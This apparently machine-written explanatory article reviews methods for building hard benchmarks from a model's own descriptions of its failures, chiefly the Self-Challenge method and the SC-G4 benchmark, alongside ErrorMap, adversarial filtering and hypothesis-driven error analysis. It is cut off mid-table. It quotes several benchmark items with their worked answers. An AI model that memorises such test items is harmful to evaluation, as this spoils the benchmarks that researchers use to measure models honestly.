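# Benchmarks built from a model's own list of its errors

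## What these benchmarks are and why they are built

Some tests for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are based on a model's own description of its mistakes. Researchers collect questions that a model got wrong and ask it to describe the patterns behind the errors. The model writes trial questions from each description, people report which ones it fails, and the model revises the description accordingly. It then writes a larger set of new questions, and people determine the correct answers. Researchers use the finished set to score that model and others.

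The fullest example is Self-Challenge, a method that Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) presented in *See What LLMs Cannot Answer*. They used it with OpenAI's GPT-4 to build SC-G4, a benchmark of 1,835 questions. GPT-4 answered 44.96% of them correctly. The process starts with questions called seed failures. An error pattern is a written description of a kind of question on which a model tends to fail, usually with instructions for writing more of them. The target model is the model whose weaknesses researchers want to find or measure, and the generator is the model that writes the new questions. GPT-4 filled both roles in Self-Challenge, which explains much of the interest in the method and several of the doubts about it.

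### Items, gold answers and tokens

A benchmark is a shared set of questions that research groups use to compare their models. Each item consists of a question and a gold answer, which is the answer the benchmark treats as correct. One SC-G4 item gives a sentence about the baseball player Joey Votto and asks how many of its words have "e" as the third letter and "n" as the last. The only word with "e" as its third letter is "Joey", which ends in "y", so the gold answer should be zero.

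A person can settle this by looking at the letters, but a language model receives only a numerical code for each token, which is a whole word or a piece of one. Software splits the text into tokens before the model processes it. Any information the model has about a token's spelling comes from training. Chen and colleagues attribute GPT-4's failures at counting letters and rearranging text to the use of tokens. This explanation is plausible given which questions went wrong, but they didn't test it by splitting the text differently.

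Gold answers can be wrong, and in difficult subjects this is not rare. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used collection of very hard questions, in which 16 official answers were incorrect or made no physical sense. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an expert audit of six physics benchmarks that found flaws in the materials or grading of every one. On the corrected sets, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved more than 90% of the questions when it had four attempts at each. These errors do more harm in a benchmark built from a model's failures than in an ordinary one. A strong model will usually "fail" an item whose gold answer is wrong, so selecting failures tends to pick up bad items along with hard ones.

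### Why fixed tests wear out

Researchers need new hard questions because models quickly master the old ones. *Dynatask* (2022), which describes software for building benchmarks, outlines a cycle in which researchers adopt a dataset, compare models on it, and make another once scores are very high. When GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, appeared in 2018, its creators thought that solving it was beyond the methods of the day. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues write in *Dynabench* (2021) that models had mastered it within a year. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, now lists the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam under "Legacy Evaluations" on its methods page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

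Saturation is the condition in which the best models all score near a benchmark's ceiling and the benchmark no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned the loss of separation into a number. They take the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, and divide it by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. For a test of n items they estimate the uncertainty as

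√[ (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n ].

The saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is this ratio. It equals 1 when the first and fifth models tie, and it falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows relative to the uncertainty. Suppose the best model scores 95% on a test of 1,600 items and the fifth scores 92%. The uncertainty is then about 5.5 percentage points, R is 0.55 and the index is 0.74, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high. With the same two scores on a test of 10,000 items, the index is 0.48. Their finding that larger tests are less saturated therefore results partly from the formula.

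By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks in the study had high or very high saturation. The index alone cannot distinguish a solved test from one on which five models are all stuck at 20%, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. Saturation is also not always a fault, since it can mean that models have learned the task if the items are sound.

A high score can also come from contamination, which means that the model's training text included test items or close variants of them, so the score partly measures memory. One defence is to keep the test private, but Akhtar and colleagues found private tests about as saturated as public ones, though their sample included only four private benchmarks. Another is to write new items, which a generator can produce in large numbers, but this protection ends when the items are published. SC-G4 has been public since 2024, so any model trained later may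 have seen its questions in training.

### Earlier ways of making tests hard

Adversarial filtering makes a test harder by removing the items that a chosen model answers correctly. *SWAG* (2018) introduced the idea in a slightly different form, for 113,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a scene. A language model wrote many wrong endings for each scene, and classifiers learned to distinguish them from the true endings. The procedure repeatedly replaced the wrong endings that the classifiers identified, until their accuracy leveled off. The best systems of the time scored under 60%, while people scored 88%. Google then released BERT, a stronger language model, which soon scored above 86%.

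BERT reached that score through fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, in this case SWAG's own training questions. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found in *HellaSwag* that when they trained and tested BERT on the four endings alone, without the scene, it still chose correctly about 75% of the time. When they also shuffled the words of each ending, it scored 60.4%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Much of the score evidently came from the style of the machine-written endings and had little to do with common sense. Zellers and colleagues then filtered a new dataset against BERT itself. BERT scored 47.3% on it, and people scored 95.6%.

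A later algorithm, AFLite, discards whole items. For *WinoGrande* (2019), a large set of pronoun puzzles, each round of filtering trained 64 simple classifiers on random samples of 10,000 items and removed up to 500 items that the classifiers had predicted correctly at least 75% of the time. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020), AFLite lowered the best score on SNLI, a benchmark of sentence pairs, by 30 points. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) objects that many of the 12,282 items left in WinoGrande did not meet the criteria for Winograd schemas, the kind of puzzle the dataset is named after. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found that AFLite can change the ranking of models and that it keeps a disproportionate number of items whose answers human annotators disagree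 on.

The other established method is to have people look for the model's errors. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) used a task in which a model reads a passage and a statement and decides whether the statement follows from the passage, contradicts it, or does neither. They paid people to write statements that the model would misjudge. Writers saw the model's prediction immediately and kept trying until it erred, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. Two other people then checked the writer's label, and a third broke ties. Only confirmed errors went into the test set, so the first model scored zero on it by design. Over three rounds, with stronger models each time, the share of attempts that yielded a confirmed error fell from 18.33% to 8.60%, and each error took longer to find.

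Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) used the same approach in *Beat the AI* to build AdversarialQA, a reading-comprehension dataset, and Kiela and colleagues based Dynabench, a public web platform for several tasks, on this approach. It is still in use. In *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, Google invites the public to submit everyday questions that current models get wrong. Submissions are open until December 15, 2026.

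People had also described kinds of failure before Self-Challenge. The writers for Adversarial NLI gave a reason for each error they provoked, and Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, later sorted the items by hand according to the type of inference they require. Williams and colleagues used their descriptions to analyse a finished test. Chen and colleagues had the model that failed write the descriptions, then used them to decide which questions to create.

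### Selecting items and selecting patterns

Selecting patterns of error instead of individual items changes what a result can establish. When researchers select questions that the target model has already failed, its error rate on them is 100%, whether the errors reflect real weaknesses or accidents.

Bartolo and colleagues measured how large the accidental part can be. They took questions that their BERT model had answered wrongly and gave them to new copies of BERT trained on the same data. The copies differed only in their random starting values and the order of the training examples. On average, they gave exactly the right answer to 19.7% of the questions. The same experiment gave 10.7% for BiDAF and 15.7% for RoBERTa, the other two models in the study. So a good part of the errors the human writers had found were specific to one training run.

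Results from current models are a similar reason for caution. Humanity's First Exam, the benchmark behind Google's public contest, groups elementary questions into families of four close variants. In the paper of the same name, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) report that the five best models answer 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When a family counts only if the model succeeds on it consistently, the average drops to 85.8%. Each of the five models still succeeded at least once in every family, so one wrong answer from such a model is poor evidence that it can't answer that kind of question.

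An error pattern, by contrast, covers questions that nobody has written yet. Using the description of counting tasks that produced the Joey Votto item, for example, means predicting that the target model will fail many new questions of that kind. To test this prediction, the generator writes a new batch and the target model answers it. The failure rate can be anywhere from zero to 100%. In SC-G4 it was 55% overall but varied widely between patterns. GPT-4 answered only 9.23% of the text manipulation items correctly, which fits that pattern's description well. It answered 68.12% of the items on logical reasoning and paradoxes correctly, so describing that area as a weak point was a rather poor prediction.

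Even when a model fails as predicted, a high failure rate may not carry over to ordinary use. The patterns include instructions to make questions harder and avoid those the target model would find easy, so the rate applies to a deliberately difficult part of a subject. The generator also produces the questions that represent the pattern, so if it writes ambiguous or unanswerable ones and people do not catch them, the failure rate will reflect those faults too.

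Before relying on such a benchmark, users therefore need to know whether its scores measure a real weakness or instead reflect wrong gold answers, grading mistakes or the tendencies of the model that wrote the items. Grading is a particular concern because the judge, which checks whether an answer agrees with the gold answer, is usually a language model too. Users also need to know whether the weakness persists after developers fine-tune a model on examples of it or replace the model with a newer one.

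## How a model turns its failures into error patterns

Self-Challenge starts from 189 seed failures. Chen and colleagues took them from four papers on the mistakes of OpenAI's models, from Twitter and other websites, and from their own use of GPT-4. Some of the questions require several linked facts, while others come from word sorting, a task in the large test collection BIG-bench. Chen and colleagues converted screenshots of failures to text by hand, then checked every question on GPT-4. This check mattered because three of the four papers have "ChatGPT" in their titles, and ChatGPT also ran on an older model, which may have produced some of the failures. They do not mention asking any question more than once, so some seeds may be one-off errors.

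One of the seeds is a logic puzzle in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. You ask a person whether they are a knight, and they say no. What are they? A knight would truthfully say yes and a knave would falsely say yes, so the person can't be either.

### From single errors to a list of patterns

Chen and colleagues write the first step of the method as a formula:

P = φ(Prompt(Q, R, C))

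Q is the list of questions, R is the list of GPT-4's answers and C is the list of correct answers. "Prompt" consists of an instruction to summarise the errors and the three lists. φ is the model, which turns an input text into an output text, and P is the list of patterns it outputs. The same model produced the wrong answers, so each answer rᵢ in R equals φ(qᵢ).

In practice this took two requests. In the first, GPT-4 received a question, its own wrong answer and the correct answer, and had to explain why and how the question had led to the error. In the second, it received the questions with these explanations and had to summarise the most common patterns. If aᵢ is the explanation of failure i, the two requests are:

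aᵢ = φ(Prompt₁(qᵢ, rᵢ, cᵢ))

P = φ(Prompt₂(q₁, a₁, …, qₙ, aₙ))

The second prompt includes neither the wrong answers nor the correct ones, so a mistaken explanation can end up in a pattern unnoticed. The first prompt also presents GPT-4's error as a fact and gives the model no option to reply that the "correct" answer is wrong.

GPT-4 could describe a pattern at any level, from grammar to gaps in its knowledge, and one question could illustrate several patterns. Chen and colleagues asked for the most common patterns but accepted ones that appeared in only one question. Each pattern had to come with advice on writing new questions that GPT-4 would fail.

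Chen and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 that accepted about 32,000 tokens at a time, too few to fit all the seeds. They therefore grouped the failures by source and ran the procedure on each group separately, so GPT-4 never compared failures from different sources. This produced 14 patterns, of which eight remained after two rounds of testing and revision.

### The eight patterns

| Pattern | What the questions do | Example from SC-G4, shortened |
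|---|---|---|
| Assumption of Existence | Ask for details of something that does not exist, often a blend of real things | What unique rule did the chess champion Anatoly Karpov introduce at the "Karpov Invitational"? |
| Bias towards More Popular or Well-known Information and Overgeneralization | Ask for an obscure fact that is close to a well-known one | Which law enforcement unit in the Philippine drug war did the authorities disband in 2017? |
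| Complex Counting or Identification Tasks | Ask the model to count or find words or letters that meet a condition | How many words in a sentence about Joey Votto have "e" as the third letter and "n" as the last? |
| Complex Logical Reasoning and Paradoxes | Set a puzzle with several linked conditions or a contradiction | A king taxes only in years with a prime number of battles. The number doubles every year, starting from 5. When does he tax for the fourth time? |
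| Complex Syntactic Structures and Multiple Clauses | Ask about grammatical links between words in a long sentence | Which words in a sentence about a cemetery have a dependency relationship with "iron gates"? |
| Recursive and Unusual Patterns | Combine unusual operations on words | Add up the alphabet positions of the vowels in "rapid", "accurate" and "scalable", and order the words by the sums. Which comes first? |
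| Temporal Ambiguity or Confusion with Specific Events | Ask about an event in a particular month, season or year | With which famous rock band did Ray Cooper tour in the fall of 1989? |
| Text Manipulation or Transformation | Ask the model to change letters or reorder words by several rules | In "auction house executive director", replace the first and last letter of each word with its opposite in the alphabet, then sort the words from longest to shortest. |

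Some of these questions require little knowledge. A patient person can solve the text manipulation item with a pencil, for example. The first and last letters of each word are replaced with their opposites in the alphabet, where the opposite of A is Z and the opposite of B is Y, so "auction" becomes "zuctiom" and "house" becomes "sousv". The full answer is "vxecutivv wirectoi zuctiom sousv".

The patterns overlap. GPT-4's first draft of the counting pattern includes two example questions: how many words in a sentence contain exactly three vowels, and how many have an odd number of letters. Both appear word for word in the first draft of Recursive and Unusual Patterns. That draft also contains a geography question, how far the French town of Aigre lies north of Angoulême, which involves no recursion or unusual operation. Its other example, replacing every "t" in "tomato" with "potato", would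 fit equally well under text manipulation. GPT-4 dropped these examples from the final version, but the pattern still calls for "unconventional counting tasks".

Some of the finished items could belong to more than one pattern. In the tax puzzle, the numbers of battles after the first year are 10, 20, 40 and so on. None of these is prime, so the king never taxes a second time, let alone a fourth. The puzzle is therefore about something that does not exist, which is the defining feature of Assumption of Existence. The question about vowels requires sorting words by a rule, as text manipulation does. It is also ambiguous, because it doesn't specify whether the word with the smallest or the largest sum comes first. The sums are 7 for "scalable", 10 for "rapid" and 28 for "accurate". Because the patterns overlap this much, a model's scores on the eight patterns do not measure eight separate abilities.

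Most of the patterns also combine instructions for writing questions with a diagnosis of why GPT-4 fails them. The diagnoses are the weaker part. GPT-4's explanation for its text manipulation errors was the complexity of the task or limits on its processing, which explains almost nothing. Its explanation for errors on little-known facts was that popular topics are more frequent in its training data, which is plausible, but the seeds contain no information about the training data. None of the eight patterns mentions tokens, which Chen and colleagues consider the likely cause of the errors with letters. GPT-4's failures on new questions written from a pattern are evidence that the instructions work, but they don't test the diagnosis.

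### Whether the model finds its own limits

Chen and colleagues' conclusion that language models "can autonomously identify their inherent flaws" is too strong for this first step, because people found the failures and supplied the correct answers. GPT-4 then sorted and described the evidence, and the prompts refer to "GPT-4" by name, as they would if a different model were doing the work.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) count a process as introspection only if it gives a model more reliable information about its internal states than an outsider could get with the same amount of computation or less. In their counterexample, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, and the person wakes up, reads the thermometer and correctly reports a fever. The report is about the person's own body, but anyone else could have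 read the same thermometer. Similarly, in Self-Challenge, the model works from its wrong answers and their corrections, which an outsider could also read.

Song and colleagues also tested whether four models from OpenAI and Google could judge their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. Each model wrote a sentence and then judged whether its temperature was high or low. When told to write a "crazy" sentence, the models almost always answered "high", whatever the real setting. They were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's.

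Correctness is closer to what Self-Challenge requires. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's internal activity contains information about its future errors that another model's activity lacks. They trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activity or another model's activity on the same question. Across whole datasets, using the model's own activity gave no consistent advantage. One reason is that the models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones.

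Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions on which one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, the model's own activity now gave a small advantage, closing about 5% of the gap between the best outside classifier and a perfect score. It gave no advantage in mathematics. The main experiments used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and a 32-billion-parameter model gave broadly similar results. These models are small by current standards, so the finding may not hold for the largest ones. If it does, a model might have some information about its gaps in factual knowledge that outsiders lack, but little about why it fails at reasoning. Self-Challenge would not capture much of this information anyway, since it only prompts the model to explain errors it is shown.

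There is some evidence of real self-knowledge in other settings. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model learned to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. The overview still calls the evidence as a whole mixed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that models can sometimes answer questions about their internal states accurately but usually fail.

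Giving the same 189 failures to another capable model, and comparing whose patterns led to more GPT-4 errors, would directly test whether GPT-4 was especially well placed to describe its own mistakes in Self-Challenge. Chen and colleagues do not report such a test, and without it there is no reason to think that GPT-4 was. The patterns can still be useful if they describe the failures well, whichever model wrote them.

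The choice of seeds limits what any model could find by this method. People designed many of the tasks behind the seeds, although Chen and colleagues present Self-Challenge as free of human task design. For example, word sorting was a BIG-bench task before GPT-4 wrote a pattern that includes sorting words by several criteria. None of the eight patterns concerns computer code, long documents or languages other than English, but this doesn't show whether GPT-4 was good at these things. The number of seeds of each kind also reflects what researchers and Twitter users found worth recording, which may differ greatly from how often GPT-4 made such errors in ordinary use.

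### The same procedure with Llama-3-70B

Chen and colleagues also applied the procedure to Llama-3-70B, an open-weights model from Meta. It produced 19 patterns, more than GPT-4 did. The first three of the 19 all concern dates. Many of the patterns are too vague to guide someone writing a question, such as "Lack of Context", "Misinterpretation of Context" and "Misunderstanding of Instructions". Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's patterns covered most of Llama's list. For example, GPT-4's pattern on complex syntax covers Llama's "Linguistic Complexity", "Complex Sentence Structures" and "Dependency Identification".

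A model's list of its own errors can omit severe weaknesses. Llama's list contains nothing on counting, logical reasoning or text manipulation, yet Llama-3-70B did badly on all three in SC-G4. With GPT-4 as the judge, it correctly answered 19.40% of the counting items, 30.57% of the logic items and one of the 271 text manipulation items.

Chen and colleagues then refined Llama's Assumption of Existence pattern, which shares its name with one of GPT-4's. Llama-3-70B could not use the pattern to write questions that made it hallucinate, or present made-up information as true. Yet it correctly answered only 43.58% of GPT-4's questions of this kind. Llama was poor at writing such questions but still vulnerable to them, so a model's failure to build a test from a pattern is weak evidence that it has overcome the problem.

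The comparison does not show which part of the process went wrong, because Llama-3-70B both made the errors and described them. If GPT-4 had summarised Llama's failures, the result would have shown whether Llama made different mistakes or described them less well.

### ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas

*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) draws on the failures of many models instead of one. ErrorMap is a method for sorting wrong answers into a taxonomy of categories and subcategories. ErrorAtlas is the taxonomy it produced when applied to 83 models on 35 datasets, in areas such as mathematics, medicine, tables, programming and the use of software tools.

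ErrorMap first analyzes each failure separately. An analyst model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, receives the question, the wrong answer, the gold answer if there is one, and up to three correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct solution must contain and checks the wrong answer against each requirement, quoting the relevant passage. It then identifies the first major error, on the reasoning that later mistakes often follow from it, and gives that error a short label. Unlike the Self-Challenge prompt, ErrorMap offers some protection against wrong gold answers, because the analyst model can leave the label blank if it finds no error.

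One example is a question about what the drug Tasmar contains. The gold answer lists the active ingredient, tolcapone, and 13 inactive ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o named tolcapone, then described the drug's use and risks. The analyst model labelled the failure "Omission of Required Ingredient List".

The next stage uses only the labels and how often each one occurs. The analyst model proposes categories from a batch of up to 500 labels, revises them as it receives further batches, and reviews the final list for overlaps. It then assigns every error to one category. The same steps divide each category into subcategories, which can be divided again, up to three levels in all. For example, "Missing Required Element" contains "Missing Contextual Details", which in turn contains "Background Context Omission".

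To keep the work manageable, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues sampled about 10% of each model's failures on each dataset, roughly 7,000 in total. The errors fall into 17 main categories. The largest is Missing Required Element, with 15.56% of the errors. Specification Misinterpretation is next with 11.5%, and covers cases where the model misunderstands the task. Logical Reasoning Error accounts for 9.09% and Counting/Enumeration Error for 4.65%.

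Ashury-Tahan and colleagues checked the taxonomy in several ways:

- They measured how many of the sampled failures fitted one of the 17 categories. The figure was 95.2%.
- They showed another model, Qwen2.5-72B, an error with its assigned category and a random alternative. It preferred the assigned category 92% of the time. This is a fairly easy test, since a random alternative will often be obviously wrong and guessing alone would score 50%.
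- They asked the same model whether the explanations of individual errors were correct. It accepted 89% of those behind ErrorAtlas.
- They reworded the prompt for explaining errors and compared the labels in 100 cases by hand. In 75 cases the labels differed only in detail or completeness, but in 25 they named a different error.
- They rebuilt the taxonomy with a larger sample and new wording, and the categories largely matched. A smaller model with half the original sample recovered only 52% of them.

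The result for reworded prompts is the most worrying. If a quarter of the explanations change when the request is reworded, the explanation of any single failure deserves little confidence, even if the broad categories are fairly stable. Most of the other checks use one language model to evaluate another's output. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and argue that checking an explanation is generally easier than producing one, though they accept that this may not always be true.

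They also compared ErrorMap with an earlier analysis in which people classified GPT-4o's errors on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The proportions of each error type were similar. This is better evidence because it comes from outside the system, but two methods can produce similar proportions while classifying many individual errors differently.

### One model's failures or many

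Ashury-Tahan and colleagues could compare many models because they sorted the errors into a fixed set of categories. They found that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro made far fewer computation errors than the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash and left its reasoning incomplete less often. GPT-4's eight patterns alone can't show whether a weakness is specific to GPT-4 or common to most models. ErrorAtlas also records how often each kind of error occurs in a known collection of tests, whereas the Self-Challenge seeds came from failures people happened to notice.

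Pooling failures, however, tilts the categories towards the mistakes of weaker models, which few people may still want to study, because sampling the same share of every model's failures takes more from the models that fail more. The frequencies also depend on the choice of datasets. A distinctive weakness in one model can be lost in a broad category. Text manipulation, for example, is GPT-4's worst pattern on SC-G4 but has no main category of its own in ErrorAtlas. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also left out many tasks on which models give a bare answer, because such answers contain too little to diagnose the error.

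The two lists also differ in that a Self-Challenge pattern describes a kind of question, while an ErrorAtlas category describes what went wrong in an answer. If GPT-4 fails the item about the auction house, it may have replaced a letter wrongly, sorted the words in the wrong order or left one out. Self-Challenge counts all three as failures of text manipulation, but ErrorMap is designed to distinguish them. Distinguishing them can change how people interpret a benchmark. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues judged that about 44% of the errors on three tests known for difficult reasoning had little to do with reasoning and came from things like miscalculation or missing parts of the answer.

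The category "Computation Error" is of limited help in building a new test because it does not specify which calculations a model will get wrong. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues did not write new questions from their categories to see whether models would fail them. Self-Challenge did this with GPT-4's patterns and used the results to decide which ones to keep.

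## Testing and refining the patterns

Chen and colleagues counted an error pattern described by GPT-4 as good if GPT-4 could use it to write new questions that it then answered wrongly. They could not score the descriptions against a correct version, because two people could describe the same failures in different words and both be right.

### The feedback loop

The first step of the test is to generate questions:

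Q = φ(Prompt(p, d))

Here p is a pattern, d is a domain, φ is again GPT-4 and Q is the set of new questions. A domain is a topic, such as a person or a railway. The prompt asks for ten questions that fit the pattern, have short answers, differ from each other and will make GPT-4 fail. When Chen and colleagues left out the domain, the questions were too similar. They used four domains, which gave 40 questions per pattern and 560 for the 14 patterns that GPT-4 had proposed.

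GPT-4 then answered the questions. People checked the answers and wrote comments on whether each question had made GPT-4 fail. The share of failures is the pattern's score, and the comments went into the next prompt:

p′ = φ(Prompt(p, Q, R, F))

R is the set of GPT-4's answers, F is the human feedback and p′ is the revised pattern. The prompt tells GPT-4 to work out why it got some of the questions right and to treat those questions as negative examples. Later automated systems extend this idea by placing failures alongside near successes. GPT-4 may make a vague pattern more specific or add a warning about questions that are too easy. The questions must still be answerable in a short phrase.

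Chen and colleagues compare the feedback to a gradient, which in ordinary training is a calculation of how to change a model's internal numbers to reduce its error. The comparison is loose because a gradient gives a direction for every number, whereas GPT-4 has to guess from the comments which change of wording would help. Chen and colleagues also describe no rule for restoring the old version of a pattern if the new one does worse.

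Chen and colleagues ran the loop for two rounds and dropped patterns that consistently did badly, meaning that more than half of a pattern's questions did not make GPT-4 fail. A pattern therefore needed about 20 failures in 40 questions to be kept. Eight of the 14 patterns met this standard. The paper does not name the other six or give the failure rates from either round.

### One pattern before and after revision

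The pattern on logical reasoning changed more than most. Its first draft was one sentence and one example.

| | First draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed weakness | Paradoxes and complex logical reasoning | The same, plus hypothetical scenarios with several variables |
| Examples | The puzzle about knights and knaves | The same puzzle, plus one about railway platforms |
| How to write questions | No instructions | Connect several logical steps, impose conditions and include contradictions |
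| What to avoid | No instructions | Questions that GPT-4 can answer with a general analysis or with facts about the topic |

The final version is much more useful to someone writing questions, but its new example, a railway puzzle, is faulty. Trains stop only at stations with prime-numbered platforms, and a platform's number doubles each time a train arrives. A train starts at platform 1, and the solver must find the platform number at the fourth station where it stops. On the most natural reading, the numbers are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Only 2 is prime, so the train never makes a fourth stop.

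The SC-G4 item about the king's taxes has the same structure, with prime numbers, repeated doubling and a fourth event that never happens. GPT-4 seems to have copied the example from the pattern, including its flaw. The scoring doesn't discourage this, because an unanswerable question that GPT-4 fails counts in the pattern's favour unless the person checking it notices the flaw.

GPT-4 revised the other patterns in similar ways. For non-existent things, it recommended questions about the findings or methods of an invented study, because GPT-4 is more likely to identify the study as invented if the question is only about its impact. For popular information, it advised against words like "unsung", which presumably signalled that the obvious answer was wrong. For time periods, it specified months or years but not exact dates. For text manipulation, it ruled out tasks with a single simple step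 and required several rules at once.

Many of these changes add steps, and most solvers make more mistakes when a task has more steps. A pattern's score can therefore rise just because its tasks are longer, even if the pattern doesn't describe the weakness any better.

### What the human feedback added

GPT-4 wrote every version of every pattern. People judged whether answers were right and commented in their own words. Chen and colleagues call these people experts in their paper's introduction, but describe all the annotators as undergraduates in the appendix. The annotators earned about $1.40 per question, so checking the 560 questions of a full first round would have cost about $800.

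The judgements are hard to do without. If GPT-4 had graded its own answers to questions it tends to get wrong, it would probably have accepted many of its mistakes, and the revised patterns would have led away from the questions that exposed them. The value of the written comments is less clear, because GPT-4 already had the questions and its answers, and a bare "correct" or "incorrect" might have been enough.

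No comparison in the study isolates either contribution. Chen and colleagues did not run the loop without human feedback, with another model as the checker, or with one-word verdicts in place of comments. They also do not report how GPT-4's failure rate differed between questions from the first drafts and those from the final versions, so even the benefit of revision as a whole is unknown. That benefit would be fairly easy to measure. GPT-4 could write questions from both versions of a pattern in the same new domains, and people could grade the answers without knowing which version produced each question.

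### Checking the 50% rule against the finished benchmark

SC-G4 provides a second test of the eight surviving patterns, because GPT-4 wrote its questions from their final versions, in 30 domains. Chen and colleagues had selected patterns with a failure rate of at least 50%, and half of the eight miss that standard here. GPT-4 failed 32% of the questions on logic, 32% on non-existent things, 34% on popular information and 43% on syntax.

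The four patterns account for 885 of the benchmark's 1,835 items. GPT-4 failed 36% of those items and 73% of the other 950, which averages to 55% overall.

One possible reason is selection on small samples. A pattern's score on 40 questions depends partly on luck, so keeping the patterns with high scores keeps some that were lucky. Their scores will tend to fall on a new test even if nothing else changes. If GPT-4's true failure rate on a pattern is 43%, about the rate for syntax in SC-G4, it still has a 23% chance of failing at least 20 of 40 questions. If the true rate is 35%, slightly above the rates for the other three patterns, the chance is only 3.6%.

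So luck could easily explain why the syntax pattern survived, but it is a poor explanation for three more patterns surviving, particularly if they had to pass twice. This calculation assumes that the questions are independent. GPT-4 wrote them in batches of ten, and if the questions in a batch were similar, the 40 together carried less information than 40 independent questions would, and patterns were more likely to survive by luck than calculated.

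The change of domain is another possible reason. GPT-4 rewrote the patterns in response to its results in four domains, so the advice may suit those domains better than others. The 30 benchmark domains, which Chen and colleagues chose at random from Wikipedia article titles, include a medieval Irish king and a state school in Australia. But they may not all have been new. The faulty railway puzzle is about the Edinburgh and Northern Railway, which is also one of the 30 titles, so GPT-4 had probably written questions about it during the revisions. GPT-4's overall score also varied less across domains than the other models' scores did, which is some evidence against a large effect of domain.

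Other changes may also have affected the failure rate. If each round ended with a rewrite, as the description of the loop suggests, GPT-4 wrote the benchmark from wording that nobody had tested. Chen and colleagues also removed 565 of the 2,400 questions GPT-4 wrote for SC-G4, because they had strayed from their pattern or did not have a definite answer. If GPT-4 had often failed such questions during the two rounds, removing them would lower the failure rate. The published results are not enough to separate these explanations. Applying the 50% rule again in a final test, on domains set aside for it, would at least have caught the patterns that no longer met the rule.

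The 50% standard may not be the right one, because it doesn't account for how often GPT-4 fails ordinary questions. A 32% failure rate on logic puzzles would be a clear weakness if GPT-4 failed only 5% of ordinary questions of similar length, but not if it failed 30% of them. SC-G4 has no baseline for this comparison, because Chen and colleagues did not have GPT-4 write questions in the same domains without a pattern.

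### Scoring a pattern as a hypothesis

Researchers can also treat a pattern as a hypothesis about which answers will be wrong, and check its predictions against answers a model has already given. *Automatically Generating Hard Math Problems from Hypothesis-Driven Error Analysis* (Fu, Heddaya and Tan, 2026) combines such checks with writing new questions. Its target model is Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta released in December 2024. The baseline is the model's 77% accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition-style mathematics problems.

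Fu and colleagues first had Llama attempt each MATH problem five times and kept only those it got wrong every time. This is a better filter than a single attempt. A problem Llama solves half the time has only a 3% chance of being kept, though one it solves a fifth of the time still has a 33% chance. But the filter doesn't remove problems whose gold answers are wrong.

They then used HypoGeniC, a method that Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models*, had developed for finding patterns in labelled data. A language model reads a few examples and proposes hypotheses. For each further example, it makes a prediction from each of the most promising hypotheses in turn. Examples that too many hypotheses get wrong go into a separate pool, and the model uses this pool to propose new ones. The method ranks hypothesis i by the reward

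rᵢ = (correct predictions ÷ nᵢ) + α √(log t ÷ nᵢ)

where nᵢ is the number of examples on which the model has tried the hypothesis and t is the number of examples so far. The first term is the hypothesis's accuracy. The second is a bonus for hypotheses with few trials, which gives them a chance to prove themselves, and α sets its size.

In the mathematics version, the model receives a hypothesis such as "the LLM is likely to fail on problems involving Prealgebra", a problem, and Llama's answer. It has to decide whether the hypothesis applies and then predict whether the answer is right. Accuracy is the share of predictions that match the true labels.

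This score is hard to interpret. According to Fu and colleagues, the examples were problems that Llama had consistently failed. If so, every label was "wrong", and any hypothesis that led the model to predict "wrong" every time would have scored 100%, so the score can't show that a topic is more common among failures than among successes. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem in their own work. One of their datasets, for example, contained 800 genuine hotel reviews and 800 fake ones, so guessing would be right about half the time. The model making the predictions can also check Llama's mathematics itself, so it may predict correctly without relying on the hypothesis.

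Fu and colleagues also varied the granularity of the topic list, meaning how finely it divides mathematics. The model could build hypotheses only from topics on the list it received. The coarsest list had seven entries, such as Algebra and Geometry. The next, which they call low granularity, had entries like "modular arithmetic, divisibility, integer properties". The finest went down to single techniques, such as completing the square. Another list, from earlier work, had more than 100 skill names that overlapped heavily, such as "algebraic_skills" and "algebraic_manipulation_skills".

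For each list, they took two high-scoring hypotheses and had Llama write new problems based on them. They removed flawed problems, determined the correct answers using stronger models and manual checks, and then gave Llama 20 problems per hypothesis.

| List of topics | Llama will fail on problems involving | Accuracy of hypothesis | Problems Llama solved |
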